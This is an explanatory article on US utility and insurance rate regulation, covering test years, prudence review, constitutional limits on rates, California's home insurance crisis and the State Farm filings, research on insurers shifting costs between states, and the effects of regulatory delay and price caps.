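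Each additional percentage point of return would add $20 million to customers' bills. The utility recovers its operating costs without a markup, so it profits only from the rate base and has a reason to build more when the allowed return is generous.

**The test year.** The numbers come from a single 12-month period called the test year. A historical test year uses costs the utility has already paid. *Forward Test Years for US Electric Utilities* (Lowry, Hovde and colleagues, 2010), another paper for the Edison Electric Institute, describes a typical timetable: a utility files in spring 2010 with 2009 costs, and the new rates apply in 2011. Commissions then adjust the data, for example by replacing figures from an unusually hot summer with those for an average one, and by adding "known and measurable" changes such as a wage rise already written into a union contract. They usually leave out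 general inflation because nobody knows it in advance.

If costs are rising, this leaves the utility short. In an example from *Future Test Years* (Costello, 2013), input prices rise 3%, the utility uses 1% more inputs and sales grow 2%, so the cost per unit sold rises about 2%. Over a two-year gap, the utility in the worked example would collect roughly $28 million too little. If that came entirely out of the $150 million return, investors would earn about 6.1% instead of 7.5%. When costs per unit are falling, the utility earns more than its allowed return for the same reason.

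A future test year uses forecasts for the year when the new rates will apply. By 2013, 23 states allowed or required one, at least for electric utilities. This makes sense in theory, since rates are for the future, but Costello, who worked at the research institute for state utility commissions, warned that utilities know much more than commissions do and have reason to forecast high costs. He also noticed that utilities ask for future test years when costs are rising, not when they are falling. Lowry and colleagues found that utilities with forward test years earned 9.2% on capital from 2006 to 2008, compared with 7.9% for those with historical ones. This could mean that forecasts track costs better or that utilities inflate their forecasts, and the comparison doesn't show which.

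A commission can refuse to let a utility charge customers for money it spent unwisely. Under the prudence test, it asks whether a reasonable manager would have made the same decision with the information available at the time. The test mattered most in the 1980s, after many nuclear and coal plants ran far over budget. State commissions heard more than 50 major cases between 1975 and 1985, and had disallowed about $14 billion of construction costs by 1989, according to McDermott.

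Many states also require that a plant be "used and useful", meaning that it is in service and benefits customers, before the utility can earn a return on it. A prudent investment can fail this test. In *Duquesne Light Co. v. Barasch* (1989), the Supreme Court let Pennsylvania keep the cost of cancelled nuclear plants out of rates, even though the utilities had been prudent to start them. Some commissions relaxed the rule in the 1970s and let utilities collect financing costs during construction, because inflation had left the companies short of cash.

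### Who has to prove what

In California, an insurer that asks for a new rate or a variance has to prove that it is justified. Consumer Watchdog argued that State Farm had to show it was in financial danger, and that Consumer Watchdog did not have to show the opposite. Federal law also requires an electric utility to prove that an increase in its wholesale rates is just and reasonable, and state laws commonly require the same for retail rates.

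In practice, the burden is lighter for past spending. Many commissions presume that a utility's costs were prudent until someone raises a serious doubt, since nobody could review every purchase. If neither the commission's staff nor the intervenors have the time or expertise to question a cost, it will probably go into the rate.

Once a regulator has set a rate, the burden shifts to any company that challenges it in court as unconstitutionally low. The company must make a convincing case that the result is unreasonable.

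### The constitutional floor

The US Constitution does not let the government take private property without compensation, and a rate so low that it amounts to such a taking is called confiscatory. The leading case is *Federal Power Commission v. Hope Natural Gas Co.* (1944). The commission valued Hope's rate base at about $33 million, against the company's claim of $66 million, and ordered it to cut its rates. The Supreme Court upheld the order. It held that a rate should be judged by its overall result, not the method used to set it, and that investors should earn a return comparable to that on investments of similar risk and high enough for the company to keep its credit and raise capital. Regulators have since been free to change their formulas as long as the result meets that standard.

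California's Supreme Court applied the same idea to insurance. In *Calfarm Insurance Co. v. Deukmejian* (1989) it upheld the 20% rate cut that voters had ordered in Proposition 103, but struck down a clause that let an insurer escape the cut in the first year only if it faced insolvency, because insurers had to be able to seek a fair return before they were close to failure. In *20th Century Insurance Co. v. Garamendi* (1994) the court upheld the commissioner's use of an industry-wide formula to carry out the cuts. It indicated that a rate is confiscatory only if the company is in deep financial hardship, and that a low profit is not enough.

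Insurers have disputed that reading, and the exact floor remains unclear. The 2021 State Farm ruling did not settle the question, because the company won on the wording of the statute. For most filings, the floor is far below the disputed rate. It matters mainly because it prevents a regulator from holding rates down indefinitely in response to public anger.

### What makes the method work

The method works best where the past contains many similar events. The car insurer in Werner and Modlin's textbook has 7,500 claims in one year, so a bad estimate soon shows up in its results. Hurricane losses are much harder to estimate, and Werner and Modlin warn that even 30 years of data may not show how much damage to expect.

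Insurers must also file annual and quarterly statements on the NAIC's standard forms, and utilities keep their books under a uniform system that regulators prescribe. An intervenor can therefore check a filing against numbers the company reported for other purposes. This doesn't prevent every dispute. For example, the State Farm group's combined statement did not show which company owned which assets, because the NAIC had designed it for statistical research.

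A published formula limits what the parties can argue about. State Farm and Consumer Watchdog disagreed widely about trend, but each used a period from the regulation's short list, and the judge could see how much the choice changed the rate. The variance for financial trouble is less precise, and it accounts for more of State Farm's increase than any technical input.

Finally, a regulator can correct a mistaken rate at the next filing. State Farm must file again by June 2027, or sooner if its finances recover to a set level, and by then its recent forecasts can be compared with actual claims. The correction usually applies only to future bills. In the 2021 case, the court also ruled that the commissioner could not backdate a rate cut and order refunds, which State Farm put at about $100 million. Customers got refunds in the 2026 settlement because the commissioner had specified in advance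 that the interim rates were refundable.

Repeated filings correct catastrophe estimates much more slowly. An insurer's catastrophe losses are below its allowance in most years and far above it in a few, so several quiet years are consistent with an allowance that is too high, too low or about right.

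## What do companies do when the approved rate is too low or too high?

An insurer whose approved rate is too low can accept lower profits, charge more in states with less strict regulators, reduce coverage, or sell fewer policies. A utility that earns too little avoids building, and one that earns too much has a reason to build more than its customers need. Economists have measured most of these responses, but their estimates all depend on what the service will really cost, which nobody can observe.

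### Charging more in other states

The most detailed evidence on low rates comes from *Pricing of Climate Risk Insurance* (Journal of Finance, 2026), by Sangmin Oh, Ishita Sen and Ana-Maria Tenekedjieva. The paper examines how home insurers react when a state limits their rate increases after heavy losses. A long draft, Oh, Sen and Tenekedjieva (2022), sets out the method.

An insurer's filing contains both the rate change its actuaries calculate it needs and the change it finally receives. Oh and colleagues collected filings from 2009 to 2019 and divided the change received by the change needed. An insurer that needed a 10% increase and got 5% scores 0.5, which was also the median score. They averaged the scores in each state, leaving out small insurers, and sorted the states into three groups. Insurers fell furthest short of their targets in the strict group, which includes California and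 North Carolina, and came closest in the lenient group, which includes Virginia and South Carolina.

This measure does not use the legal categories of prior approval and file-and-use, which are a poor guide to what insurers do. Insurers in file-and-use states usually wait for approval, because refunding customers after a rejection would be expensive. Associations of regulators and insurers described the same practice in *Homeowners Insurance* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

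Insurers might exaggerate the rates they need, which would make an ordinary regulator look strict. Oh and colleagues tested for this in several ways. If insurers in strict states were only padding their target rates, they should have earned as much there as elsewhere, but they earned less. Their targets also rose by similar amounts after losses in strict and lenient states, so any padding was probably about equal in both.

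The average insurer in the data sells in about 15 states, so the economists could compare how the same company behaved under different regulators. After heavy losses in a lenient state, the company tended to file for a higher rate there and get it. After heavy losses in a strict state, its rates there hardly changed, and it raised rates in lenient states instead. According to *How Insurance Regulation Moves Climate Risk Across State Lines*, a web summary of the published article, a $1 billion loss in a strict state raised prices in lenient states by 5.2%, while the same loss in a lenient state raised prices by 0.3% in strict states and 0.8% in other lenient ones.

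California and Virginia differ in many ways besides their regulators, so Oh and colleagues also compared ZIP codes on either side of a state border, where homes a few miles apart face nearly the same weather and building costs. In the 2022 draft, they compared the price of a standard policy covering $350,000 on a 30-year-old house across 11 pairs of neighbouring states, one strict and one lenient. After a disaster elsewhere, such as the 2017 California wildfires, prices rose by 7% on the lenient side and 2% on the strict side, according to the web summary. In the draft, the extra increase came from insurers that did a substantial share of their business in the state where the disaster happened.

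That last result is the best evidence that insurers were recovering money and not simply learning about risk. If insurers had learned from the California fires that houses burn more easily than they thought, companies with no California customers should have raised their prices too.

Oh and colleagues offer an explanation for why an insurer that could profitably charge more in Virginia had not already done so. An insurer normally keeps its price below the most it could charge because it wants to keep customers for years. A large loss leaves it short of capital, so it raises prices to earn more now and accepts losing customers later. In the draft, publicly traded insurers shifted costs more than others did, which fits this account because investors watch their quarterly results. Insurers with plenty of capital also shifted costs, so a shortage of capital can't be the whole explanation.

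The published results differ from the draft mainly on exits.

| Finding | 2022 draft | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient-state rates after losses elsewhere | 0.94% higher per year after large out-of-state losses | 5.2% higher after a $1 billion loss in a strict state |
| State borders, after a distant disaster | Exposed insurers' rates rose 3–6% more on the lenient side | Prices rose 7% on the lenient side and 2% on the strict side |
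| Insurers leaving a state | Rare: 0.17% a year for large insurers and 0.44% for small ones, though more common in strict states | Insurers increasingly leave strict states, and state-backed plans grow |

The first two rows use different units, so the larger published figure does not necessarily mean a larger effect. The third row shows a real change in emphasis. In 2022, Oh and colleagues treated the rarity of exits as part of the explanation, because an insurer that stays in a strict state has to find the money elsewhere, whereas the published abstract lists exits among the effects of strict regulation.

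Rates diverged from risks over time. In the draft, a ZIP code's expected losses were strongly linked to its rates in lenient states but only weakly in strict states, where rates were furthest below losses in the riskiest places. From 2009 to 2019, rates grew 4 percentage points less in strict states than elsewhere, although strict states tended to suffer larger losses. Oh and colleagues estimated that rates in strict states would have grown about 20 points more if all states had been equally strict and insurers had not shifted costs. Lifting the limits in strict states accounts for 13 points of that change, and ending the extra increases elsewhere accounts for 10.

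State regulators dispute this interpretation. The Casualty Actuarial and Statistical Task Force's *U.S. Homeowners Insurance Rate Regulation* (2026), a draft white paper by a committee of the NAIC, argues that the gap between the rate an insurer calculates and the rate it gets proves very little. Insurers often request less than the full increase they calculate to stay competitive, and the calculated rate is one of a range of reasonable estimates. A regulator may also reject a filing only because the insurer sent too little supporting data.

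The task force also reports that the NAIC's research centre read insurers' filings from Iowa before and after a 2017 hailstorm in neighbouring Minnesota, and from Virginia before and after the 2017 hurricanes and the 2018 California wildfires. None of the filings included losses from another state, and the centre found no sign that insurers had changed their methods to get a higher number. Some insurers raised their profit allowance, one of them from 6% to 7%, while others cut theirs.

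The Virginia review is a fair test because Virginia is lenient and California is strict, but it is a weak one. Reading a few dozen filings would probably not reveal an extra 1% a year, and it could not detect the more frequent filing that Oh and colleagues found. The task force's definition also makes cross-subsidy hard to find because it requires rates to be unjustified in both states. An insurer that moved from the bottom of the reasonable range to the top in Virginia, purely because of a fire in California, would not count. The task force has a better point about the measure of strictness, because no test can fully separate what a regulator refused from what an insurer chose not to request.

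### California's insurers stop selling

Prior approval controls the price of a policy, but it doesn't require a company to sell one. In May 2023 State Farm General stopped accepting new applications for home insurance in California. It cited construction costs, its growing exposure to catastrophes, and the market for reinsurance, the insurance that insurers buy for themselves. In March 2024 it announced that it would not renew about 72,000 existing policies, about 30,000 on houses and similar property and 42,000 on apartment buildings.

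At the time, California's formula left out one of those three costs and delayed another. Insurers could not charge customers for reinsurance, and they had to estimate future wildfire losses from past ones, so growing exposure raised rates only after the fires had happened. State Farm therefore had a reason to shrink even if the regulator approved every rate the formula allowed.

Insurers can also reduce what a policy covers. Consumer groups and an insurance services company told GAO that some insurers now pay only the depreciated value of an old roof, or add a separate deductible for roof damage. Insurers make these changes in response to risk in both lenient and strict states, but the changes matter more where a company cannot raise its price. The customer pays the same premium for less coverage and finds out after a storm.

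Homeowners who cannot find a private insurer turn to the FAIR Plan, California's insurer of last resort, which mainly covers fire. According to GAO, it grew from about 200,000 home policies in 2020 to about 450,000 in 2024. About 78% of the growth was in areas with major or worse wildfire risk.

Private insurers still bear some of the risk, because the plan can charge the state's insurers if it runs short of money. In February 2025, after the Los Angeles fires, it charged them $1 billion, and the commissioner let them pass part of that on to their customers. A homeowner in a safe part of Sacramento therefore helps pay for losses in neighbourhoods her insurer has left. *The Regulatory Paradox of Climate Insurance* (2026), a law review article, describes this as a general pattern in which insurers move climate risk to policyholders and the public.

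### The bargain: better rates for more policies

In September 2023 California's insurance commissioner announced a set of reforms called the Sustainable Insurance Strategy. Insurers could use wildfire catastrophe models and include the net cost of reinsurance in their rates, as most other states already allowed. In return, an insurer that used the new methods had to commit to selling more policies in areas the commissioner had designated as short of coverage.

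The main commitment is for an insurer's market share in those areas to reach 85% of its statewide share. A company with 10% of the state's home insurance market would have to sell at least 8.5% of the policies in those areas. Smaller companies can promise a set amount of growth instead.

Under prior approval, a regulator can refuse a price but has nothing to offer a company that is thinking of leaving. The reform tries to fix this by letting the commissioner approve a higher rate in exchange for a promise to sell, which gives the commissioner some influence over both price and availability. But the higher rate starts to bring in money on a fixed date, while the company has about two years to meet its commitment. The insurer therefore has an incentive to start charging the higher rate quickly and delay the promised sales, so the outcome depends on whether the commissioner enforces the promise.

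So far the higher rates are easier to see than the extra policies. Consumer Watchdog counted $571 million in rate increases requested by insurers. GAO said the effect of the reforms was unknown because the state had not fully put them in place by September 2025. State Farm promised in its settlement to keep some policies, but that promise expires too soon to show whether insurers will return to risky areas for good.

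### Cheaper cover and more claims

A low price can also change how customers behave. Massachusetts is a good test case because its insurance commissioner set car insurance prices for the whole state until 2008. The commissioner held down premiums for the riskiest drivers and towns and made up the difference by charging safer drivers more.

Richard Derrig and Sharon Tennyson examined the results in a 2011 article in Risk Management and Insurance Review. They reasoned that a driver who pays less than the expected cost of their claims has less reason to drive carefully, choose a cheaper car or give up driving. They compared claim costs in Massachusetts with those in other states over several decades, then compared towns within Massachusetts. Claim costs grew faster in Massachusetts than would be expected from other states' costs, and faster in the towns that received subsidies.

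The comparison of towns can't show on its own that the subsidy changed how people drove, because a town where claims rise quickly will end up with a subsidy anyway if the commissioner limits its premiums. The comparison with other states avoids this problem, though Massachusetts differs from them in more than its insurance rules. Together, the two results make it likely that the subsidy raised costs and that safer drivers therefore paid for some accidents the system had encouraged.

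The same reasoning applies to houses, though the effects take longer. Cheap insurance makes a house in a fire-prone canyon easier to buy and gives the owner less reason to replace a wooden roof. Oh and colleagues raise this concern, but they did not measure whether low rates led people to build in riskier places.

### Returns set too high

For utilities, the approved rate is usually too high. In 1962 the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed that a company whose allowed return exceeds its true cost of capital will use too much capital, because it earns a profit only on capital.

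The utility from the earlier example has a rate base of $2,000 million and an allowed return of 7.5%. If investors would accept 6.5%, customers pay $150 million a year for the return on investment when $130 million would be enough, and shareholders keep the other $20 million.

Suppose demand is growing in one suburb. The utility could build a substation for $100 million and recover the cost over 40 years. It could also pay customers to use less power at peak times, which would cost $95 million over the same period with future payments discounted at 6.5%. The utility earns nothing on these payments, but on the substation it earns an extra 1% each year on whatever part of the cost customers have not yet repaid, which over 40 years is worth about $10 million today.

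| Option | True cost | What customers pay | Extra profit for shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay customers to use less | $95 million | $95 million | $0 |
| Build the substation | $100 million | $110 million | $10 million |

The utility therefore prefers the substation, and customers pay $15 million more than they need to. Of this, $10 million goes to shareholders and $5 million is waste. If the allowed return were 5.5%, the substation would cost shareholders about $10 million, and the utility would avoid building it even if it were the cheaper option.

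*Rate of return regulation revisited* (Dunkle Werner and Jarvis, 2026) provides the newest estimates of the size of this problem. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis used a database of rate cases to study the return on equity, the part of the allowed return that goes to shareholders. The working-paper version (Dunkle Werner and Jarvis, 2025) covers all the major US electric and gas utilities over four decades. The return shareholders require has to be estimated because no contract fixes it. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis used the capital asset pricing model, a standard method that bases the required return on how much a company's shares move with the stock market.

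Regulators allowed returns on equity between one and five percentage points above these estimates. Comparisons with bond yields and British regulators' decisions also pointed to a large premium. Utilities' credit ratings hardly changed over the period, so increased risk probably does not explain the premium.

Each extra percentage point of return on equity was associated with 2–4% more capital, according to the 2026 abstract; the 2025 version estimated 3–4%. Equity usually finances about half of a utility, so the example's one-point gap in overall return is about a two-point gap in return on equity. By the newer estimate, that utility would own about 4–8% more capital, or $80–160 million on its $2 billion rate base. In the working paper, most of the extra electricity investment went into local distribution grids rather than power plants or long-distance lines.

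Dunkle Werner and Jarvis estimate that high returns cost US consumers an average of $7 billion a year. The range in the working paper is $3–11 billion, depending on the assumptions about shareholders' required return. Most of this cost comes from higher returns on capital that utilities would have owned anyway. The extra capital that high returns encourage utilities to add, known as the Averch-Johnson effect, accounts for much less, and they call this effect largely second-order for consumers.

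These estimates are less certain than they look. The economists mainly compared each utility with itself over time, and they tried and rejected several methods that might have better isolated cause and effect. A regulator might also allow a higher return because a utility is about to start a large building programme, which would produce the same pattern. More capital is not always wasteful, because slow permits and other obstacles can leave a grid with too little investment. A generous return may partly offset those obstacles, though it is an expensive way to do so.

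### When utilities stop building

Regulators have also set returns too low. Eastman (1986) compared electric utilities' returns with their cost of capital from 1973 to 1982. From 1975, utilities earned less than regulators allowed, and after 1979 the allowed returns were themselves below what stock investors required. By Averch-Johnson logic, a utility in that position should avoid building.

After commissions disallowed $14 billion of construction costs in the 1980s, economists worried about the effect on later investment. A power plant is useless anywhere else, so once a utility has built one, a commission can cut the price and the utility will keep running it as long as the price covers fuel and staff. A utility that expects this will not build the next plant, even if customers need it.

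Thomas Lyon and John Mayo tested this in a 2005 article in the RAND Journal of Economics, using utilities' investment decisions from 1970 to 1991. They reasoned that if commissions were opportunistically taking utilities' money, every utility in the state would fear the same treatment and invest less, whereas if commissions were punishing bad management, only the penalized utility would have reason to change. They found that utilities whose costs were disallowed invested less, while most other utilities in the same state did not. The main exception was other utilities that owned nuclear plants, which had the most reason to expect the same treatment.

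The result suggests that a commission can refuse to pay for a bad investment without discouraging investment across the industry, as long as other companies can see why it refused and believe their own position is different. The nuclear owners did not believe their position was different. The evidence is also limited because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than utilities had expected. Many companies had little need for new plants anyway, so a reluctance to invest would have been hard to detect.

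### Does rate regulation do more harm than good?

Critics of rate regulation argue that holding prices down hides a cost and then increases it. They say that in strict states, homeowners can learn little about their risk from their rates, people in other states pay part of the cost, and insurers eventually leave. According to slides the NAIC published for a meeting of state regulators, insurers first stop taking new customers, then decline to renew old ones, then withdraw or fail, while the insurer of last resort grows. *Regulatory Delays and Disparities Challenge the Homeowners Insurance Market* (2025), by the industry's own Insurance Research Council, similarly reports that the gap between requested and approved rates widened between 2010 and 2024 and weakened insurers' results.

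Defenders of rate regulation reply that wildfire losses, not rate rules, drove insurers out of California. The losses came first, and insurers raised their estimates of wildfire risk after the fires of 2017 and 2018. State Farm announced its 72,000 non-renewals about three months after the state approved a 20% increase in its homeowners rates, so the increase did not prevent them. Florida lets home insurers use a rate before approval, yet its insurer of last resort still had one of the largest market shares in the country in 2023. Florida doesn't clearly support either side, however, because its regulator was also among the slowest to approve rates.

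GAO compared 32 states from 2014 to 2023 and found support for both explanations. The market share of a state's last-resort plans rose by about 0.6 percentage points with each extra $10 billion in average disaster costs, and by about 0.5 points with each extra 60 days in average approval time. These increases are large compared with the national share of 2.5% in 2023, but GAO warns that the associations do not show causation. The location of the FAIR Plan's growth also fits both explanations, because insurers would leave the most fire-prone areas first whether they feared fire or the state's formula kept rates furthest below cost there.

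The two explanations are compatible. Wildfire raised the cost of insuring these homes, and the rate rules limited how much of that cost insurers could recover. If the rules were the only obstacle, the 2023 bargain should bring insurers back once their rates can reflect catastrophe models and reinsurance costs. If insurers are unwilling to hold so much wildfire risk at any price homeowners would pay, the bargain will raise rates but do little to make coverage more available. Data on new policies in the designated areas over the next year or two should help distinguish these possibilities.

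Defenders also draw on Oh and colleagues' own results to answer them. In lenient states, rates grew faster than expected losses, which suggests that insurers there were charging more than their costs justified and that competition did not stop them. The draft shows that insurers shifted costs even into the more competitive lenient states, though less than into other lenient states. If so, the remedy could as easily be stricter review in Virginia as looser review in California. Critics answer that if every state were strict, insurers would have nowhere to recover their losses and more of them would leave.

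Home insurance also gives its buyers little choice. Mortgage lenders require it, and few people can compare two policies in detail. Shearer lists high premiums, refused claims and insurers' threats to leave a state among the problems in today's market. *You're probably paying more for insurance lately* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) describes an analysis that found insurers pay out a smaller share of premiums in claims than they did decades ago. Companies told the newspaper that the cost of repairing homes and cars had pushed premiums up. That explains higher premiums, but higher repair costs would also raise claims, so they alone would not lower the share that insurers pay out.

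Insurers can point out that home insurance often loses money before investment income is counted. GAO calculated that claims and expenses exceeded premiums in 22 of the 30 years from 1995 to 2024, with an average loss of 4.2%. In 2024, investment income turned a $1.8 billion loss on home insurance into a $6.9 billion profit.

The evidence against holding rates far below expected costs for years is fairly strong. It is a much weaker case against requiring insurers to justify their rates, because a regulator can review every filing carefully and still approve what the data support. It also doesn't show what strict regulation saves. Consumer Watchdog estimates that public challenges to large filings cut Californians' home premiums by as much as $2.25 billion between 2002 and 2023. The group counts the difference between what insurers requested and what they received as savings, while Oh and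 colleagues use nearly the same difference to measure how far rates fall short. Which interpretation is closer to the truth depends on how much of the insurers' requests reflected real costs.

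## What does regulatory delay cost, and what does it achieve?

Regulatory lag is the time between a change in a company's costs and the change in its approved rate. Most of it comes from the months a regulator spends deciding on a filing and the years a rate stays in force before the next review. Slow decisions mostly do harm, because a company whose costs are rising loses money while it waits. Keeping a rate in force for longer can do some good, because a company that cuts its costs keeps the savings until the next review.

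### How long regulators take

California's insurance regulator took an average of 274 days to approve a home insurance filing in 2020, 309 in 2021 and 349 in 2022, according to Jacobs and Woleben (2023) of the data company S&P Global. It approved 97 filings in 2020 but only 41 in 2022. The Insurance Research Council, which insurers fund, puts California's 2024 average at 321 days, twice the 2018 figure, and found that the national average had risen by more than 40% since 2010.

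Newer figures are medians. Woleben and Zawacki (2026) analysed nearly 32,000 home insurance filings from 2016 to June 2026. ZestyAI, which sells software to insurers, covers the year to May 2026 in *How Long Does It Take to Get a P&C Rate Filing Approved?* (2026).

| Figures from | Period | California, days | United States, days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobs and Woleben | 2022 | 349 (average) | not given |
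| Insurance Research Council | 2024 | 321 (average) | not given |
| Woleben and Zawacki | 2016 to June 2026 | 225 (median) | 35 (median) |
| ZestyAI | Year to May 2026 | 197 (median) | 36 (median) |

California may have become faster at reviewing filings, but the drop from 349 to 197 days exaggerates the change because the first figure is an average and the second a median, and a few very long waits raise an average while barely affecting a median. According to the California Department of Insurance's *2025 Annual Report of the Commissioner*, all but one of the filings approved under its Sustainable Insurance Strategy took less than 120 days. But the department counts from public notice, after it has accepted a filing as complete, and leaves out filings still waiting. Insurance Business' *44% of US rate filings draw a regulator objection, report finds* cites a longer official figure, an average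 of 256 days for filings without an intervenor.

The national median is close to the 30 days of early access that the June 2026 executive order offers the government for a frontier model, but states vary widely. In ZestyAI's data, New York took a median of 220 days and New Jersey 177, while Wisconsin took less than one day, South Dakota one and Alabama two. Alabama requires prior approval for home insurance, so that requirement does not by itself make a state slow. Adams (2015) similarly found in *The Troublesome Legacy of Prop 103* that California took longer over car insurance filings than Washington and Louisiana, which also required prior approval. Colorado had an even longer median than California in Woleben and Zawacki's data, but only because some of its filings stayed open long after the new rate had taken effect.

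Regulators and insurers spend much of the review time on questions about the filing. Regulators sent at least one formal objection to 53% of the home insurance filings that ZestyAI counted, and to every one in California. In Georgia, the median filing took 30 days without an objection and 187 with one. Filings that draw objections are probably harder to begin with, so objections don't cause the whole difference. Some objections are about missing forms, which an insurer could avoid by reading the state's checklist.

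Companies and regulators blame each other for the longest waits. Allstate waited 773 days, from April 2021 to June 2023, for a 4% rate increase in California. The state's insurance department said that Allstate's first answers were inadequate and that it had to send 13 requests for information. Allstate said it responds promptly. The department said it sent those requests between June 2021 and April 2022, which leaves the last 14 months unexplained.

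### What a long decision costs an insurer

Suppose an insurer collects $1 billion a year in premiums, which exactly covers its costs on the day it files for a new rate. Its costs grow 10% a year, and the regulator takes 349 days to approve the rate. By then its costs are 9.5% higher. During the wait, the insurer collects $956 million in premiums and its costs exceed them by an average of 4.7%, so it loses $44.9 million.

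Approval doesn't close the gap at once, because home insurance policies usually last a year and customers start paying the new rate only when they renew. If renewals are spread evenly, the insurer collects another $500 million at the old rate over the next 12 months. Costs on those policies exceed the old rate by an average of 13.1%, which adds $65.5 million to the shortfall. The table repeats the calculation for other waits, assuming the new rate covers the full cost of each policy once it renews.

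| Decision time | Rise in costs by approval | Total shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | 0% | $16 million |
| 35 days, the national median | 0.9% | $21 million |
| 225 days, California's median | 6.1% | $66 million |
| 349 days, California's 2022 average | 9.5% | $110 million |

With a profit allowance of 5% of premiums, the 349-day wait costs the insurer more than two years' profit. A wait of the national median length would cost it about five months' profit, and it would lose most of that even with same-day approval.

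An insurer can reduce the damage from delay by filing earlier or by filing again before the last increase takes effect. GEICO did the latter in June 2023, when it asked California for a 20.8% rise in car insurance rates 11 days before an approved 6.9% rise began. These tactics help when costs grow steadily and predictably, but not when a disaster suddenly changes the forecast or when the wait could last from six months to two years.

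The insurer's customers benefit from the delay at first, because they pay $110 million less than their cover costs. This is one reason consumer advocates see less urgency than insurers do. The benefit lasts only as long as the company keeps selling to them, and some insurers leave the market. If costs were falling, the same delay would favour the insurer.

### Why a fixed rate rewards cost cutting

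Economists like long-lived rates because they give a utility more reason to cut its costs. Suppose the utility from the earlier examples, which is allowed to collect $700 million a year, could spend $25 million on software that would save $10 million a year. If the commission reset rates every year, the utility would keep $10 million before the commission passed the saving on to customers. It would lose $15 million on the project, so it wouldn't start it. If rates stayed fixed for five years, the utility would keep $50 million and come out $25 million ahead. Customers would pay nothing extra during those five years and save $10 million every year after that.

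The economist Alfred Kahn denied that regulatory lag was a "deplorable imperfection" of regulation. In his view, freezing rates punishes inefficiency and wrong guesses and rewards their opposites, much as competition does. *State Performance-Based Regulation Using Multiyear Rate Plans for U.S. Electric Utilities* (Lowry, Makos and colleagues, 2017) quotes him alongside James Bonbright, another authority on utility rates, who thought commissions recognised this benefit in practice.

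For decades, utility rates stayed in place for long periods by accident. About a third of utilities went through no formal rate review between 1958 and 1972, and another third had only one, according to research that the economist Paul Joskow recalls in a 2024 article. Demand was growing and inflation was low, so few companies needed to file for new rates. When inflation rose in the 1970s, they filed far more often. Lowry and colleagues reproduce a survey that counted 17 electric rate cases from 1963 to 1967 and 119 from 1973 to 1977. Because frequent rate cases weaken the incentive to save money, utilities had the least reason to do so when their costs were rising fastest.

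### Price caps and multi-year plans

A price cap makes the long-lived rate deliberate. The regulator sets a starting price and then lets it change each year by a formula, known in Britain as RPI − X:

allowed price change = inflation − X

Under an RPI − X price cap, a company may raise its prices each year by the rise in the retail price index (RPI) minus the productivity gain the regulator expects (X). With inflation at 4% and X at 1.5%, the price may rise 2.5% a year, or 13.1% over five years. A company that holds its cost growth to 1.5% a year sees its costs rise only 7.7% over the same period, and it keeps the difference. Because the formula uses general inflation and not the company's own spending, the company gets timely increases and still has a reason to save.

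William Baumol (1982) and Stephen Littlechild (1983) proposed nearly the same price formula for telephone companies, but for different reasons. Baumol wanted to protect American companies' earnings from inflation between rate cases and reduce the number of cases. Littlechild wanted to restrain the newly private British Telecom until competition could do so. Joskow points out that both expected regulators to review the formula from time to time, Littlechild after about five years. Competition did arrive in telecommunications, and most price regulation there faded away, but nobody expects the same for local power lines.

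Electricity regulators therefore use multi-year rate plans. A typical plan allows one rate case every four or five years and adjusts revenue in between by an inflation index or a forecast. Because a company can also save money by letting service decline, many plans set targets for outages and customer service, sometimes with penalties. Massachusetts Electric had to pay about $13.7 million for missing some of its targets, when its annual net income for rate purposes was about $80 million.

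The incentive weakens as a plan nears its end. If the utility in the software example had the idea with two years left, it would recover only $20 million of its $25 million. Some regulators let companies keep part of their savings after the plan expires. A Massachusetts settlement in 2000 let the utility add up to $66 million of proven savings to its revenue requirement in later rate cases. When the plan ended, the utility asked for a large increase and claimed no savings.

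### How much longer-lived rates save

In a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study for the US Department of Energy, Lowry and colleagues modeled an imaginary power distributor that could choose among several ways to save money. Under a five-year plan, the utility's costs improved by 0.51% a year more than under rate cases every three years, which left them about 5% lower after ten years. If customers took a quarter of any earnings above or below the target, the annual gain fell to 0.27%.

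They then looked at real utilities and found 29 that had gone 14 years or more without a rate case since 1980. During those stretches, the companies' productivity, counting labour, materials and capital, grew 0.80% a year, compared with 0.52% for all the US utilities in the sample over the same years. In other years, the 29 companies did no better than the rest. Of the 29, 21 beat the national trend. A gap of 0.28 percentage points a year would lower costs by about 3% over ten years.

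The difference is statistically significant, but the study doesn't clearly show that the fixed rates caused it. Lowry and colleagues acknowledge that some of these utilities avoided rate cases because their costs were likely to grow slowly anyway, for example because they had just finished building power plants or had merged. Several of the 29 utilities also belonged to the same corporate groups and faced the same conditions, so they are not 29 independent tests. Lowry also runs a consulting firm that advises on multi-year plans.

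Results under formal plans are mixed. MidAmerican Energy in Iowa went without a rate case from 1997 to 2013, and its productivity grew 1.16% a year, against 0.42% nationally. It had performed very badly before then, so some of this growth was probably catching up. New York's utilities barely beat the national trend under short plans. Utility Dive reported that in California, which has used multi-year plans longest, productivity fell 0.14% a year while national productivity grew 0.43%. Lowry told Utility Dive that California's were the only plans he could find with below-average results.

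National productivity data also fit the theory, but loosely. Productivity in electric, gas and sanitary services grew 3.9% a year from 1949 to 1972, when rate cases were rare, and did not grow from 1973 to 1986, when they were frequent. The oil shocks, slower growth in demand and overbuilt power plants could explain much of the change on their own.

Joskow concludes that US regulators are adopting incentive regulation slowly and in pieces. About a dozen states have comprehensive plans or are working on them, and 39 have some form of incentive, by one count. Plans begin with an ordinary rate case, and no state uses a simple price cap alone for local electricity distribution. A 2022 Massachusetts order devotes about 450 pages to the traditional calculation of costs and a little over 100 to the new incentive plan. Joskow considers the two methods complementary, and says most commissions have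 too few staff to design elaborate schemes.

### Deadlines that regulators can avoid

The deemer clause is the most direct remedy for slow decisions, yet California's average wait has been far longer than either of the clause's deadlines, 60 days and 180 days. The Los Angeles Times' *State regulators will fast-track reviews of rate hikes sought by home insurers* (2024) explains that when the department was about to miss the 60-day deadline, it routinely asked the insurer to waive it, then asked for further waivers 30 days at a time.

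Insurers could insist on the 180-day deadline, but they had reason not to. The commissioner can call a hearing without anyone's request, and under *California Insurance Code Section 1861.05* the deadline does not apply if the commissioner rejects the filing after a hearing or if "extraordinary circumstances" exist. An insurer that insisted would therefore probably have got a hearing or a rejection instead of its rate. As a side effect, the deadline gives a regulator who isn't ready a reason to reject the filing.

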